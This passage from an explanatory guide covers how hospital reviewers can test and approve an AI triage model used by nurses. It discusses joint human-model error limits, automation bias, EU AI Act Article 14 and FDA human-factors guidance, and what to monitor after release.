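For the triage model, the gate reviewers might set two limits. Nurses using the model must make fewer errors than the model alone, even with both rates at the top of their ranges. They must also assign a dangerously low level to no more patients than nurses working without the model. The gate reviewers can apply the second limit separately to children, older patients and any other group for which they suspect the model is weaker.

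If the results meet every limit, the gate reviewers can approve the model. If the results meet the limits for adults but not for children, the reviewers can reasonably approve it for adults only, provided the software hides the model's level when the patient is a child. A written instruction to ignore the level would rely on another untested human check.

Redesign makes sense when the test reveals a fixable cause, such as a screen that looks the same whether the sepsis alert found nothing or never ran. The hospital then has to test the new design. The FDA did not accept a promise of extra training or better instructions unless the manufacturer had data showing that the change worked. If nurses do worse with the model than without it and nobody can identify a plausible fix, the gate reviewers should refuse the model.

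A model passes only if the cautious end of the range, not just the average, is within the limit. The testers can collect more cases, but they should decide beforehand how many and when to stop. A team that checks after every few cases and stops at the first good result is much more likely to pass a bad model.

### What the EU and US rules require

Neither the EU's AI Act nor US guidance on medical devices sets a maximum for how often people may accept wrong advice. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the part of the Act on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to trust the output automatically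 or too much.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard on its own, since doctors trained to evaluate AI still did worse when given flawed advice. Testing people and the model together would give much better evidence that oversight works, but Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not explicitly require it.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Two people who check the same suggested match may make the same mistake, so testers should measure how often both miss an error.

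Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, which include emergency patient triage;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

For most systems already in use by then, the rules will apply only if the design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the European Commission may also limit Article 14 for products covered by other laws that provide equal protection. The Commission must specify these limits by 2 August 2027, so a medical-device manufacturer can't yet be sure which parts of Article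 14 will apply.

The current US guidance, FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (revised August 2026), makes nonbinding recommendations. Research Collective, a human-factors firm, reports that the revision updated definitions and documentation but kept the framework of the 2016 text. Under that framework, representative users perform every critical task with the final design in realistic conditions. A critical task is one in which a mistake could cause serious harm, and the test should include rare ones if the harm could be severe.

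The 2016 minimum of 15 people is enough to expose common problems. If a confusing screen misleads one user in ten, there is a 79% chance that it will mislead at least one of the 15. Fifteen people are too few to measure a low acceptance rate unless each person sees several seeded errors.

A second guidance, in use since 1 August 2026, covers how much human-factors information manufacturers should send to the regulator. FDA's town-hall transcript, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), gives the example of software that detects lesions in the digestive tract. If the manufacturer changes the detection algorithm but not the interface, users or labelling, it needs to submit only a conclusion and a short summary. FDA staff stressed that manufacturers must still manage the risks, whatever they submit.

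That approach saves paperwork, but a new algorithm can make different mistakes even if the screen looks the same. Doctors who caught the old mistakes may miss the new ones. A hospital that buys such an update should therefore ask for results from tests of doctors and the algorithm working together, even if the regulator did not.

In January 2025 the FDA also published a draft specifically about AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, with an appendix on usability evaluation. Henry and Forton (2026) report that the draft contains detailed advice on human factors, including validation testing. Their firm, Emergo by UL, still described it as a draft in mid-2026.

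### What to measure again after release

The nurses in the joint test are new to the model. They may come to rely on it more over time, or less, as the Kentucky judges did with their risk tool. The hospital should therefore measure both rates again after about three months, and then at regular intervals.

Each month, clinicians who can't see the model's levels can score a random sample of patients. Their scores can be used to estimate the model's current error rate and how often nurses accept wrong levels or override right ones. To find missing sepsis alerts, analysts also need to check the records of patients who developed sepsis. The rate at which nurses agree with the model isn't a measure of whether they catch its errors, but if it suddenly rises from 94% to 98%, someone should find out why.

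A monthly sample of 200 patients contains about ten wrong levels, so it takes six months to collect 60. Replaying 60 seeded errors to a group of nurses is quicker. If the acceptance rate was 20% in the original test, the gate reviewers could agree to reopen the approval when nurses accept 18 or more of the 60. Assuming the misses are independent, this rule gives a false alarm about 4% of the time if the rate is still 20%, and detects a rise to 35% about 80% of the time.

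Other events should reopen the approval without waiting for a new measurement:

- The developers release a new version of the model. Even a more accurate version needs a new test, since wrongful overrides may then outweigh the corrections.
- The hospital changes the screen, the nurses' workload or the kinds of patients it sends through triage.
- The model's error rate, overall or for one group of patients, exceeds the limit that the gate reviewers set.
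- A patient comes to harm through a kind of failure that was not on the original list.

A single accepted error of a kind already on the list does not show that anything has changed, because an approval based on an assumed 20% acceptance rate already allows for about 100 such errors in every 10,000 patients. The hospital should still investigate it, especially if the patient was harmed.

These triggers are broader than the legal ones. The AI Act defines a substantial modification as an unplanned change to the system that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose. A new shift pattern would not count as one, though it could change how nurses use the model. The law firm Steptoe notes that providers of high-risk systems must still have a plan for monitoring them after release. It also notes that the European Commission must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

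The original approval should also specify what happens to the model while the gate reviewers reconsider it. If nurses have become slightly less likely to catch needlessly high levels, the model can probably stay on. If they have begun to miss sepsis cases they would catch without the model, the hospital should hide its output until the reviewers finish.
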